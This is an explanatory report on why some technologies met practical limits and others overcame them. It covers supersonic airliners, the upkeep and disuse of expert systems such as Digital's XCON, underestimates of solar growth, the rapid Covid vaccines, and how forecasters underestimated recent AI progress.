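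One way to meet the proposed limit is to fly only slightly faster than sound. Sound travels at roughly 660 miles an hour at cruising height and 760 near the ground, where the air is usually warmer. This difference bends the boom upwards as it descends, and if the aircraft flies slower than about 760 miles an hour in still air, the boom bends back up before it reaches the ground. The American company Boom Supersonic demonstrated this with a small test aircraft in February 2025.

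The technique gives up most of the speed that makes a supersonic airliner attractive. At 760 miles an hour, an aircraft is only about a third faster than a 747 and would save roughly an hour between New York and Los Angeles. The safe speed would vary with the weather. An aircraft like the X-59 could go faster, but the FAA's proposal would prohibit its quieter boom if the pressure exceeded 0.11. The agency wants more research first, and the international body that sets aviation standards does not expect to finish a rule for low-boom aircraft until 2031.

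Airport noise needs a separate rule. The president's order requires the FAA to finish its noise standards by June 2027, and the agency does not expect a manufacturer to apply for approval of an airliner with only the overland rule in place. It still authorises individual test programmes, including one by Hermeus, which is working on much faster aircraft (FAA's *Petition for Authorization To Exceed Mach 1*, 2026).

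Boom Supersonic's planned airliner, Overture, would carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7. When United Airlines agreed to buy 15 of them in 2021, the first was due to leave the factory in 2025, fly in 2026 and carry passengers by 2029. None left the factory in 2025. None of the three large engine manufacturers would supply an engine, so Boom decided to develop its own, called Symphony. The company now has to finish and certify both a new engine and a new aircraft, and a delay to either would hold up deliveries.

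Engineers now have better tools and materials than Concorde's designers did. Computers can replace much of the wind-tunnel testing, and carbon fibre withstands heat but weighs less than metal. The engines of Boom's Overture are meant to be quieter at airports, though the design makes them somewhat less efficient at supersonic speed. But with 80 seats, Overture would produce about 90,000 seat-miles an hour, fewer than Concorde. Boom intends to compete with business-class seats, which take up far more room than economy seats and sell for several times the price. Overture compares less badly with a 747 on that basis, but its market is limited to passengers who can pay business-class fares, and Boom would need enough of them to support hundreds of sales.

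## Why did most early commercial expert systems fall out of use?

Expert systems were rule-based programs that did jobs such as choosing an antibiotic or assessing a loan application. Because a program costs almost nothing to copy, they avoided the manufacturing problems that delayed ITER and made Concorde expensive. Companies began using them for routine work around 1980, and investors soon expected a market worth billions of dollars.

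One survey followed a group of early commercial expert systems from 1987 to 1992, and only about a third were still thriving at the end. Integrating the systems into the company was a larger difficulty than missed technical or economic goals, which did not explain most of the losses. Owners had to keep the rules correct, connect the system to company data, persuade employees to use it, and replace developers who left.

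### How a rule-based system works

Each rule has an IF part, which lists conditions, and a THEN part, which lists actions. The program keeps a list of facts about the current case. It searches for a rule whose conditions match the facts and carries out that rule's actions. Because the actions have changed the facts, it searches again, and it stops when no rule matches.

These three invented rules complete a customer's order for a computer. A controller is a circuit board that runs a disk drive.

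1. IF a disk drive has no controller, THEN add a controller.
2. IF a controller has no slot and a cabinet has a free slot, THEN put the controller in that slot.
3. IF a controller has no slot and no cabinet has a free slot, THEN add a cabinet.

Suppose a customer orders a disk drive and a computer whose only cabinet is full. At first only rule 1 matches, so the program adds a controller. Rule 3 now matches, so the program adds a cabinet. That creates a free slot, so rule 2 matches and the program puts the controller there. The programmer never specified the sequence 1, 3, 2. If the first cabinet had contained a free slot, the program would have used only rules 1 and 2.

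Rules were attractive because a programmer could add one without planning every sequence in advance. But suppose the manufacturer launches a disk drive with a built-in controller. Rule 1 now adds a part that nobody needs, and rule 3 may add a cabinet to hold it. Someone has to notice the mistake, trace it to rule 1, and either correct that rule or write a more specific one that takes priority. This takes minutes with three rules, but with thousands, the programmer may not know which other rules depend on the one that needs to change.

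### R1 at Digital Equipment Corporation

Digital Equipment Corporation, a large American computer maker, let customers choose their own components. A typical order for its VAX-11/780 computer had about 90, including cables and cabinets. Employees called technical editors checked that the parts would work together, added missing ones, and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) report in *Expert Systems* that Digital had tried three times to automate this work and failed. They attribute the failures at least partly to conventional programming, which made it hard to see how the pieces of a program affected each other.

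In December 1978 the computer scientist John McDermott and a colleague from Carnegie Mellon University proposed using rules instead. Digital would not pay until it had seen a prototype. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott describes writing one with about 250 rules in three months. It handled simple orders correctly, but McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. Five months later the program, called R1, had about 750 rules.

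That autumn, six specialists checked R1's work on 50 real orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten concerned details that the human editors did not normally work out. In January 1980 Digital began using R1 regularly in production. The whole project had taken less than one person-year.

Digital did not seriously consider how to fit R1 into its factories' work until then. From May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports had five roughly equally common causes: wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, data entry errors, and misunderstandings by the person complaining. The first three were faults in R1 itself, so it was at fault in about 24% of orders. In the trial, R1 had made 12 mistakes in 50 orders, which is also 24% if each mistake affected a different order. But people at Digital had expected R1 to get at least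 90% of orders right soon after the trial.

One complaint was about something R1 did by design. About a fifth of orders lacked a necessary part, and R1 added it, as McDermott had intended. But the factory built what it could from such an order and asked the customer about the rest, so R1's diagrams showed a machine that the factory was not going to build. The developers had to change R1 to configure these orders twice, once with the extra parts and once without the components that depended on them.

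Digital also set up a group of 12 people to look after R1. It had a manager, three people to collect component data, five to maintain and extend the rules, and three to work out how different departments should use the program. In a year, this group would supply more than 12 times the labour that the version that passed the trial had needed. Some of that work went into new abilities, such as configuring other computers, rather than upkeep.

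R1 later became known as XCON, and its rule base kept growing. In this table, the counts after 1980 carry the year of publication.

| Date | Rules | State of the program |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype |
| September 1979 | 750 | Ready for its trial |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten to remove duplication |
| December 1980 | 850 | Corrected and given new functions |
| 1984 | 2,500 | Configures all VAX-11 computers made in the United States |
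| 1986 | 3,500 | Also configures the more complicated PDP-11 computers |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules change every year |

The last row comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). Changing half of 6,200 rules in a year means changing about 12 every working day. XCON still performed well, but it was becoming harder to change, so Digital designed a new rule language, RIME, and started writing a successor in it.

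XCON was nevertheless a very good investment. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. Digital had spent more than 50 person-years on it by then. Even at an assumed $200,000 per person-year, that comes to about $10 million, less than half of one year's savings. Yet Bobrow and colleagues report that Digital almost cancelled the project three times. The name "expert system" had led people to expect an instant expert, and the early program kept making mistakes.

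### The costs that came after the prototype

Getting rules out of specialists, which developers called "knowledge acquisition", was slow because specialists could not simply list what they knew. Those at Digital noticed missing rules only when they saw R1 make a mistake, so McDermott had to build a faulty program to find out what it lacked. For two parts of the task, the specialists wrongly swore that they had described everything. R1 needed twice as many rules for special cases as for the basic task, so a prototype that worked on simple orders gave a poor idea of the effort remaining.

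A company may also have no single expert to ask. When Xerox built a system to help design the paper path inside photocopiers, the developers found the knowledge was spread among many engineers. Some could produce a plausible design but not analyse whether it would work, while others mostly analysed their colleagues' designs.

Supplying the data that expert systems needed was a separate expense. Digital had no complete record of the 420 components available for the VAX, and much of the information was not machine-readable. Collecting it took three person-months, as long as writing the prototype. Other companies had the data but could not easily connect it to the new software. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a thesis based partly on interviews with people from the industry, lists incompatibility with customers' internal systems among the reasons the sellers failed. If a loan program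 can't read the bank's account records, a clerk has to retype them for every loan application.

Special hardware made this worse. Researchers had written many early systems in Lisp, a programming language that was slow on ordinary computers, and companies such as Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. sold computers designed to run it. Digital had rewritten R1 in another language because its Lisp software was slow, but in 1986 Bobrow and colleagues thought Lisp machines had become fast and cheap enough that this might no longer be necessary. But ordinary computers were improving quickly too. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), a trade newsletter review, reports that sellers of Lisp tools realised in 1987 and 1988 that very few companies wanted them. Lisp workstations still made up about 20% of the hardware used for expert systems in 1989, but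 companies had bought most of them earlier.

Buyers preferred tools that ran on personal computers or on the mainframes (large central computers) they already owned. LIMSWiki's *Expert system* adds that personal computers let business departments build their own systems without going through the company's computing staff, many of whom had little interest in learning the new skills.

Testing took time from the same specialists who had supplied the rules. At Digital, they spent eight hours on the first of the 50 trial orders, two on the second, and about one on each of the rest, or about 58 hours in total. If all six specialists were present throughout, the trial took almost 350 hours of their time, yet it covered only a tiny fraction of the orders customers might place. A large change to the rules could require another round of testing.

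Handing XCON over from its developers to maintainers was harder than Digital expected. In *R1 And Beyond*, Polit, a Digital employee, writes that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. Most of the engineers who took over XCON were not AI experts, and none knew the language it was written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon. The XCON group had no time to maintain Digital's second system, XSEL, which helped salespeople choose components, so the company had to train more people. Training each maintainer eventually took about a year, including a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

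McDermott found it straightforward to add rules to R1 once the specialists had supplied them, but an engineer who helped with the transfer remembers it as harder. In a comment on Software Memories' *AI memories*, the engineer says that new rules often sent the program into an endless loop, and that the developers spent hours finding the cause. They eventually made the rules depend on a counter that forced them to run in a set order, which gave up much of the flexibility that was supposed to be the method's advantage. The comment was written from memory decades later, but it fits what happened to XCON as it grew.

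### Gill's survey

*Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) provides the best evidence of what happened to systems at other companies. Starting from a catalogue of commercial applications compiled in 1987, Gill traced an important subset by telephone and collected detailed information on each. Between 1987 and 1992, most fell into disuse or were abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive. If the rate of loss was constant, about a fifth of the remaining systems were lost each year, and half were gone in a little over three years.

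Gill concluded that failure to meet technical or economic objectives did not explain why so many systems were short-lived. Four other problems mattered most:

- Users did not accept the system.
- The company could not keep its developers.
- The system ran into trouble when it passed from development to maintenance.
- The organisation's priorities changed.

The catalogue probably made expert systems look more successful than they were, because a list of commercial applications was unlikely to include projects that never got beyond a prototype. The share of all projects that survived to 1992 was therefore probably well below a third. But companies also abandon ordinary software, so the survival rate alone does not show that expert systems had unusually short lives. Showing that would require comparing them with similar conventional programs from the same years.

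Gill describes the four causes as managerial, but two of them are partly technical. Losing a developer is much more damaging if nobody else can understand the rules, and a handover is more likely to fail if each change has unexpected effects. A manager could truthfully say over the telephone that "the developer left" without mentioning that the program was hard to maintain. Gill's result is therefore good evidence that most of these programs could do their jobs when they were new, but weaker evidence that the rule-based method contributed little to their disappearance.

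### British companies and Nokia

d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, in *Expert systems in UK business*, updated a 1984 survey for the Alvey Directorate, which ran Britain's national computing research programme. They approached 15 organisations that seemed likely to have interesting experience, including five service companies such as consultants and software houses. Even in this favourable group, the most experienced companies had only 8 to 12 working systems, and a slightly larger number had two to five. Some famous names had yet to put a single system into use.

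The British systems were mostly small. A typical one took three person-months to two person-years to build, and most ran on cheap personal-computer software, so expensive Lisp machines cannot explain why there were so few. According to the survey, the causes were secrecy, poor organisation, fear of the technology and its cost, and a lack of commitment from management. These resemble Gill's managerial causes, but they delayed the adoption of new systems, whereas Gill studied systems that companies were already using.

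The two British consultants disagreed with Polit about upkeep. They considered it a serious responsibility but much less of a burden than maintaining large business programs in COBOL, a conventional language. The size of the systems probably explains the difference. A program with a few dozen rules is easy to read, while XCON had thousands and had to keep up with a changing product range. The survey also warned that developers must design a large system to be large from the start. R1 grew from a prototype, and its maintainers ended up replacing the language as well as the rules.

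Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen helped develop eight expert systems at Nokia, the Finnish electronics company, between 1986 and 1990. They looked back at these systems in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (2002).

| System | Task | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| NICAD | Designing industrial plants | A spin-off company rewrote it in an ordinary language and still sold it |
| RFT | Designing radio circuits | Only the graphical interface survived |
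| Nokia Planner | Planning projects | Another company took it over; possibly still in use |
| CabCon | Designing cables | In limited use until 1996 |
| DXCON | Configuring telephone exchanges | In regular use until about 1997 |
| DMG | Finding faults in radio links | In regular use until about 1992 |
| DXLib | Finding technical documents | Still in use |
| MATIAS | Assessing farm loans for a bank | Possibly still in use |

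Three of the eight applications had disappeared, a better record than Gill found. But the developers had chosen their most influential and widely used ones, and several of the survivors had stopped being expert systems in the original sense. RFT was supposed to contain the design rules of experienced engineers. A prototype was easy to build, but the developers could not keep the rules up to date, and the goals of a design changed while engineers were working on it. The users kept the part that let them draw circuits on a screen. Nokia Planner could schedule a project automatically, but its users mostly preferred to move the tasks around themselves.

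CabCon's technical limits led to a problem of user acceptance. Its rules covered too few kinds of cable, so engineers often needed to change its answers, which was awkward because it had no graphical interface. Users might have tolerated either fault alone. DXCON, by contrast, fell out of use because the market for fixed-line exchanges declined. Nokia had used it to configure several hundred deliveries of telephone exchanges, even though some operations took half an hour.

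Nurminen and colleagues also summarise a study of 130 expert systems at the chemical company DuPont, most of them very small and built by one person. The importance of the problem and the characteristics of the developer helped predict success, but management support did not. This casts some doubt on the British complaint about weak management commitment, although a small program that one employee writes for their own department needs less support than a system like XCON.

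### What the industry had promised

Wall Street had expected a $4 billion market for expert systems. According to Gill, the real market was smaller by an order of magnitude, which implies sales of around $400 million. Even forecasts for the following year were too high. At the start of 1989, Cutter Information Corp. predicted how many software tools for building expert systems American companies would buy that year, and a year later it published these estimates of actual sales:

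| Type of tool | Sold in 1988 | Forecast for 1989 | Sold in 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized, for personal computers and workstations | 3,500 | 7,000 | 4,500 |
| Mainframe | 175 | 400 | 237 |

Part of the first miss was a counting error, because the newsletter's original figure of 4,500 mid-sized sales for 1988 included some European sales. Even from that starting point, its forecast required growth of 56%, and actual growth was about 29%. Income from mainframe tools came much closer to the forecast, doubling from $11 million to about $22 million, compared with a predicted $25 million.

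The expert-system market was therefore still growing while many of its companies were failing. The same newsletter counted several hundred medium-sized to large systems and several thousand smaller ones in use in early 1990, and described customers as increasingly confident. Sellers of Lisp machines and specialised tools had misjudged what customers would buy. A forecaster who looked only at company failures would have underestimated how many people were using expert systems.

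Some of the forecasts were promotional. In Software Memories, a former stock analyst recalls receiving a record bonus for helping to raise money for Teknowledge, the most heavily promoted of the new companies. Its standard demonstration used about 40 rules to recommend a wine for a meal. When the analyst asked for something more serious, the company said it lacked the resources. In hindsight, the analyst saw this as a warning about how hard the technology was to use.

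Consultants made large claims too. Butler Cox's *Expert Systems in Business* (1987) told British managers that such systems could "assist, or even replace" human experts. It argued that computers had automated clerical work and would increasingly automate the work of professional and technical staff. This forecast described a general direction, and its summary gave no date, so it is harder to prove wrong than the $4 billion figure. But it was much too strong as a description of what rule-based programs would soon do for most businesses. The British survey found that working systems were useful only in very narrow areas.

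In 1981 the Japanese government, companies and universities began the most ambitious plan, the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to make artificial intelligence a reality by 1992. Two years later, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which warned Americans that Japan might take the lead. Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor, had co-founded both Teknowledge and its competitor IntelliCorp. Phillips calls the book's prose "inflationary" and says it succeeded in directing money into AI research. Britain started the Alvey programme in response to the Japanese project.

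The Japanese project did not reach all of its goals, and the expected Japanese dominance never came. The explanations that Phillips collects from later books include excessive expectations, the difficulty of setting up a new kind of research institute in Japan, and a lack of enthusiasm among researchers. These are mostly problems of research and organisation, so the project is a poor example of a finished technology that companies failed to deploy. Its publicity did, however, affect companies trying to deploy simpler technologies. d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that managers were hearing expert systems described in three incompatible ways: as an expensive dream, a new way of programming, or a revolution that might improve on human abilities. Many managers sensibly waited for the experts to agree.

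### Did the rules fail, or their deployment?

A conventional program doing the same job would also have needed Digital's component data and constant changes as Digital launched new products. Factory staff would still have objected if it ignored the way they handled incomplete orders. These practical constraints apply to almost any business software, so they did not come from the use of rules.

Other weaknesses came from the method. Its designers assumed that experts already had the necessary rules in their heads, which was often false, as Nokia found with circuit design. Unlike today's language models, the programs generally could not improve by analysing large amounts of data. They also had no reliable way to recognise a case outside their competence. MYCIN, the best-known medical system, contained rules linking symptoms to diseases but no model of how a disease causes its symptoms. Bobrow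 and colleagues note that systems of this type often did not record the limits of their knowledge. The engineer who worked on R1 recalls later seeing rule-based programs for diagnosing computer network faults give absurd answers to problems slightly beyond their rules.

Digital had to revise its expert system, XCON, to cover new products, and interactions among thousands of rules made each revision harder. The maintenance burden therefore came partly from Digital's changing products and partly from the rule-based design. Rules were still the better choice, because earlier conventional programs had failed completely at the same task.

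The two disappointments probably had different main causes. Deployment problems explain most of the disuse that Gill found, because the systems in the catalogue had already shown they could do something useful. The limits of the method better explain why the market stayed so small. Rules suited narrow tasks with knowledge that specialists could put into words, and each company had a limited number of such tasks that justified a year of work and a permanent maintenance team. Perfect integration would have kept more of the early systems in use, but it would not have let them replace professionals in general.

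### Rules under other names

Defenders of the technology reply that it succeeded but came to be called other things. People in the industry told Phillips that once a program worked, nobody called it artificial intelligence any more. There is evidence for this. The core of an expert system became the "rules engine", a component that applies a company's rules inside larger software. Neuron Data, which sold expert system software in the 1980s, eventually became part of Fair Isaac, a company known for credit scoring. American Express used an expert system to support credit decisions, and airlines used them for scheduling and aircraft maintenance.

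*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use, and reported that many had cut the time for a task from days to hours or less. Useful systems were therefore common, but companies usually publish such reports when a system is new, so the records don't show how long the systems lasted. A system described in 1988 could have been gone by 1993.

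The change of name also makes survival hard to measure. Bobrow and colleagues pointed out in 1986 that an ordinary payroll program contains a lot of expert knowledge about tax, so the boundary between expert systems and other software was never clear. If a bank moved its lending rules into its main loan software and switched off the original program, a survey might count the expert system as abandoned even though the bank still used the rules to decide loans. A survey would make the opposite error with RFT, counting it as a survivor because engineers were still using its interface long after Nokia had given up on its rules.

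## When did forecasters make too much of practical limits?

Solar power is the best-documented case of forecasters expecting too little. For about two decades, official forecasters repeatedly expected the yearly market for solar panels to level off, but it grew more than thirtyfold between 2010 and 2025. The makers of Covid-19 vaccines also overcame limits on development and production much faster than one would have expected from past vaccines, although they relied on years of earlier research. Most recent AI forecasts were too low as well, but mainly because forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do, so they are little evidence that forecasters made too much of limits on manufacturing or deployment.

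### A hundred forecasts from 1967

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright asked a panel to grade the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that eight judges independently scored each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). A forecast passed if its average score was 2 or lower, and about 45% did. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates, so Muehlhauser concludes they were hugely overconfident.

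About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications passed, compared with about half or fewer in every other field. The best-rated forecasts included satellite broadcasts to homes and the pervasive use of computers in business, while human hibernation was among the worst-rated. The economist John Kay lists other misses, such as personal flying platforms, undersea colonies and giant supersonic jets.

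Albright's explanation is that electronics were already getting steadily better and cheaper by 1967, so forecasters could extend a visible trend. Falling costs also let more people experiment, and their inventions kept the trend going. The military forecasts that Kott and Perconti graded show a similar gap between information technology and heavy equipment.

Even in their best field, Kahn and Wiener underestimated how cheap the technology would become. Kay points out that they expected people to use terminals connected to a giant central computer and did not foresee personal computers. The 80% score does not reflect this mistake because the panel graded only the innovations on the list.

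The grading was also fairly rough. The judges disagreed most about vague entries, such as new techniques for keeping fit. The pass mark was also strict. If seven judges gave a forecast a 2 ("Okay") and one gave it a 3 ("Not Yet"), the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed. Since the same judges and pass mark applied to every field, strictness alone can't explain why computing forecasts did better than the rest. They might have done better partly because they were easier to make. Muehlhauser notes that nobody had asked other experts in the 1960s to rate the same innovations, so it is hard to know which forecasts were obvious at the time.

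### Two decades of low solar forecasts

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes a World Energy Outlook every year. For many years, the Outlook's main scenario described what would happen if governments followed the policies they had announced. Critics have compared these scenarios with the solar capacity the world later built, measured in gigawatts (GW) of output in full sun.

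The early figures in the table come from *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), published by Unearthed, Greenpeace's news site. A solar developer reported the 2012 figure in RenewEconomy's *IEA misses the point on solar*, and the 2018 figure comes from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The last row shows the IEA's most ambitious scenario, net-zero global emissions by 2050, as Lopez, Keiner and Breyer describe it in pv magazine.

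| IEA outlook | Solar capacity added in the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2010 | 1–5 GW in 2015 | 50 GW in 2015 |
| 2012 | 26 GW a year on average until 2035 | 97 GW in 2017 |
| 2018 | Falling to 90 GW a year by 2035 | 664 GW in 2025 |
| 2022 (net zero) | A peak of 657 GW a year in 2040 | 664 GW in 2025 |

The critics favour solar power, but that bias can't explain gaps this large. They also underestimated its growth. The developer who attacked the 2012 outlook thought a total of 2,000 GW by 2035 was more realistic, but the world passed 3,000 GW in early 2026, according to pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW*.

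Commercial forecasters also underestimated solar growth, so Unearthed's suggestion that the IEA was politically constrained or biased against renewable energy can't be the whole explanation. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly solar additions to peak at 120–125 GW through 2024. The world added about 595 GW in 2024. Errors were much smaller over shorter periods. The research firm BloombergNEF's forecasts, made in the first quarter of each year, have averaged about 10% below that year's installations since 2011, according to pv magazine.

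Cost forecasts were also too pessimistic. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams had produced them with the large models that economists use to study climate policy.

| | Yearly fall in cost | Total fall over ten years |
|---|---|---|
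| Average projection | 2.6% | 23% |
| Upper limit of all the projections | 6% | 46% |
| Actual | 15% | 80% |

Enthusiasts' forecasts were more accurate, but still too pessimistic. In 2020 solar power cost less than a quarter of what the IEA had forecast in 2010, and less than half of what Naam, a technology writer, had forecast in 2011 (Naam 2020, *Solar's Future is Insanely Cheap*).

### Why forecasters expected solar to level off

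The IEA defended its caution in *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, written after the 2018 outlook. Annual solar additions had been growing by 27% a year. The agency calculated that at this rate they would exceed 2,100 GW in 2030, over six times the capacity of all the power stations built in 2015. The combined policy goals of the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India required only about 70 GW a year.

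The agency also argued that low costs do not guarantee growth. Wind power was about 30% cheaper than solar in 2017, yet yearly wind additions had fallen from 65 GW to 44 GW in two years. Solar panels also all produce most of their electricity around midday, so each new one is worth less once a country has many.

These concerns were sensible, but the growth rate that the IEA doubted turned out to be almost exactly right. Growth of 27% a year from 97 GW in 2017 gives 656 GW in 2025, and the world actually added 664 GW. Additions were well below the trend in 2020, at only about 135 GW, but then caught up.

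In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Koomey argues that the agency treated government policy as the main cause of growth and neglected the effect of mass production. The cost of solar panels had historically fallen by 20–25% each time their cumulative production doubled. If the world had about 500 GW of panels and added 100 GW a year for 20 years, cumulative production would double a little more than twice. Panels would then become 40–50% cheaper even if the yearly market never grew, and a price cut that large would probably attract new buyers.

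Another possible cause is the limits that modellers build into their programs. Way and colleagues explain that a model that always picks the cheapest technology may switch the whole world to solar implausibly fast. Modellers prevent this by capping yearly growth or setting a "floor" below which costs cannot fall. They had little evidence about where to set these limits, and actual solar costs repeatedly fell below the floors.

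The midday problem is a real practical constraint, but in the IEA's own analysis it would affect India mainly after 2030. It therefore could not justify a forecast that the world market would stop growing in 2018.

Some of the data were also out of date. The 2012 outlook assumed that solar systems would cost $2.60 per watt between 2012 and 2015, but the developer writing in RenewEconomy said that leading builders were already charging 30–40% less for large ground-mounted systems. The scenarios in the latest climate-panel database still have this problem. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) finds that 85% of their solar costs are above its own median forecast, and attributes the difference to how strongly future solar costs depend on the current cost. For wind, the scenarios and the paper's forecasts agree well.

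### Were the solar scenarios forecasts at all?

The IEA's main defence is that its scenarios show where existing policies lead and do not predict what will happen. On that view, a scenario is untested if policies change. Unearthed replies that governments did not become ten times more ambitious between 2005 and 2010. But China raised its solar target for 2020 58-fold, from the 1.8 GW it set in 2008 to the 105 GW it set in 2016. The IEA's defence is therefore stronger than its critics allow.

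Holding policy constant does not excuse the cost projections, though. The projections that Way and colleagues plotted against actual costs came from the scenarios with the strongest climate policies and the fastest technical progress, and they were still too high. Policy and cost also affect each other. China could afford to raise its target partly because panels had become cheaper, and its orders then made them cheaper still. A scenario that holds policy constant leaves out the effect of falling costs on policy.

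The market may now be levelling off. Growth in yearly additions slowed from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). The trade association SolarPower Europe expects additions to fall by 8% in 2026, which would be the first drop in more than 20 years, largely because China changed its policies. The IEA was right that policy could stop the growth. But its 2018 scenario had yearly additions shrinking to less than one-seventh of what the industry installed in 2025.

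### A vaccine in eleven months

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, less than eleven months later. The fastest vaccine development before that, for mumps in the 1960s, had taken about four years. Anyone forecasting from past vaccines alone would have expected a much longer wait.

Researchers had already done much of the work. The vaccine contains messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. In 2005 researchers found how to alter RNA so that it caused less inflammation. The fatty particles that carry the mRNA into cells came from decades of research on drug delivery, and in 2018 regulators approved a medicine that used similar particles. Studies of related coronaviruses had shown which protein to copy and how to keep it in the right shape. Anthony Fauci,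 the US government's best-known infectious-disease scientist, knew this research well, and his March 2020 estimate that a vaccine would take 12 to 18 months was only slightly too long.

The steps that went quickly in 2020 were testing and manufacturing. Companies overlapped stages they normally complete in sequence. Governments agreed to buy doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, which removed most of the financial risk of building production lines early. Virus transmission was also high, so the trials collected enough infections to produce a result within months.

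Even so, Pfizer and BioNTech cut their 2020 production target from 100 million doses to 50 million, partly because they had trouble obtaining raw materials. They made about three billion doses in 2021. Pfizer mixed the RNA with its fatty coating in small devices and increased output by running many of them side by side, which was quicker than designing a large one.

Some vaccines failed despite money and urgency. The German company CureVac also developed an mRNA vaccine with government support, but withdrew it after it prevented only 48% of cases in its main trial. It may have done worse than Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines because CureVac had not altered its RNA as they had.

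### Who underestimated AI?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting political events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

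*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, was among the most accurate forecasts. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described. *AI 2027* presented this scenario as the single most likely course of events, but the team's median forecast was slower.

In the table, FrontierMath is a test of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of programming. Task length is the time the work would take a skilled person.

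| Subject | Forecast | Result | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Capability |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | Capability |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 | Capability |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 | Capability |
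| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% | Adoption |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Adoption |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion | Adoption |
| Effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet | Adoption |

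The revenue figures are annualised, meaning that they show what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was higher than most, but AI had already passed it by the end of 2025, when the score was 40%. Todd gives two reasons for such errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 Todd often guessed halfway between the new trend and the slower old one. Todd also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as tiny, although on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

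Todd published these results in October 2026, before the year ended, which probably makes forecasters look somewhat too pessimistic. A year-end forecast can be shown to be too low as soon as AI passes it, but it can't be shown to be too high until the year ends. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. But this bias can't explain the largest gaps, such as the decades between the researchers' estimate for mathematics and the actual date.

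Forecasters' biggest errors were about what models would be able to do, and they resemble errors about when a technology will first be shown to work. A model can solve a mathematics problem without a new factory, a customer or a change in anyone's job, so these errors are not evidence that forecasters made too much of practical limits.

The adoption forecasts are more directly relevant to practical limits, and their results are mixed. People used AI at work somewhat more than forecasters expected and spent much more on it. But most forecasters were right that it would not yet have a large effect on output or jobs. This is consistent with companies buying AI quickly but taking longer to reorganise their work around it.

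None of these forecasts was directly about physical supply, such as the number of chips or power stations, and the revenue figures are only indirect evidence of it. OpenAI and Anthropic must have had enough computing capacity to serve customers paying $100 billion a year, but revenue does not show how much more they could have sold with extra capacity.

### What made the limits give way

Manufacturers made both solar panels and mRNA vaccines in small, repeatable units, so they could expand by adding more of the same equipment. Each production cycle was short, so engineers could correct a fault in the next batch, whereas a fault in a power station might have to be corrected in the next station. Governments guaranteed much of the early demand. Pfizer converted existing plants, and solar companies could draw on methods and equipment from the electronics industry. Many companies competed to make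 solar panels, so one company's failure did not stop progress.

These conditions are uncommon. Way and colleagues find that the inflation-adjusted costs of most technologies stay roughly constant over time. Nuclear power has become more expensive, and the cost of capturing carbon dioxide has not fallen in 50 years of commercial use. A forecaster who assumed that practical limits would always be overcome, as they were for solar panels, would be wrong about most technologies.

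Solar thermal power met some of the conditions and still failed to spread. These plants use mirrors to concentrate sunlight, and the heat drives a turbine. The mirrors are small and identical, companies already made suitable turbines, and several governments paid generous subsidies. In 2009–10 the IEA expected 147 GW of capacity by 2020. According to Carbon Brief's *Four charts that show what a solar powered future looks like*, the agency delayed that date by seven to ten years when the world had only 4 GW. By the end of 2020 the world had only about 6 GW.

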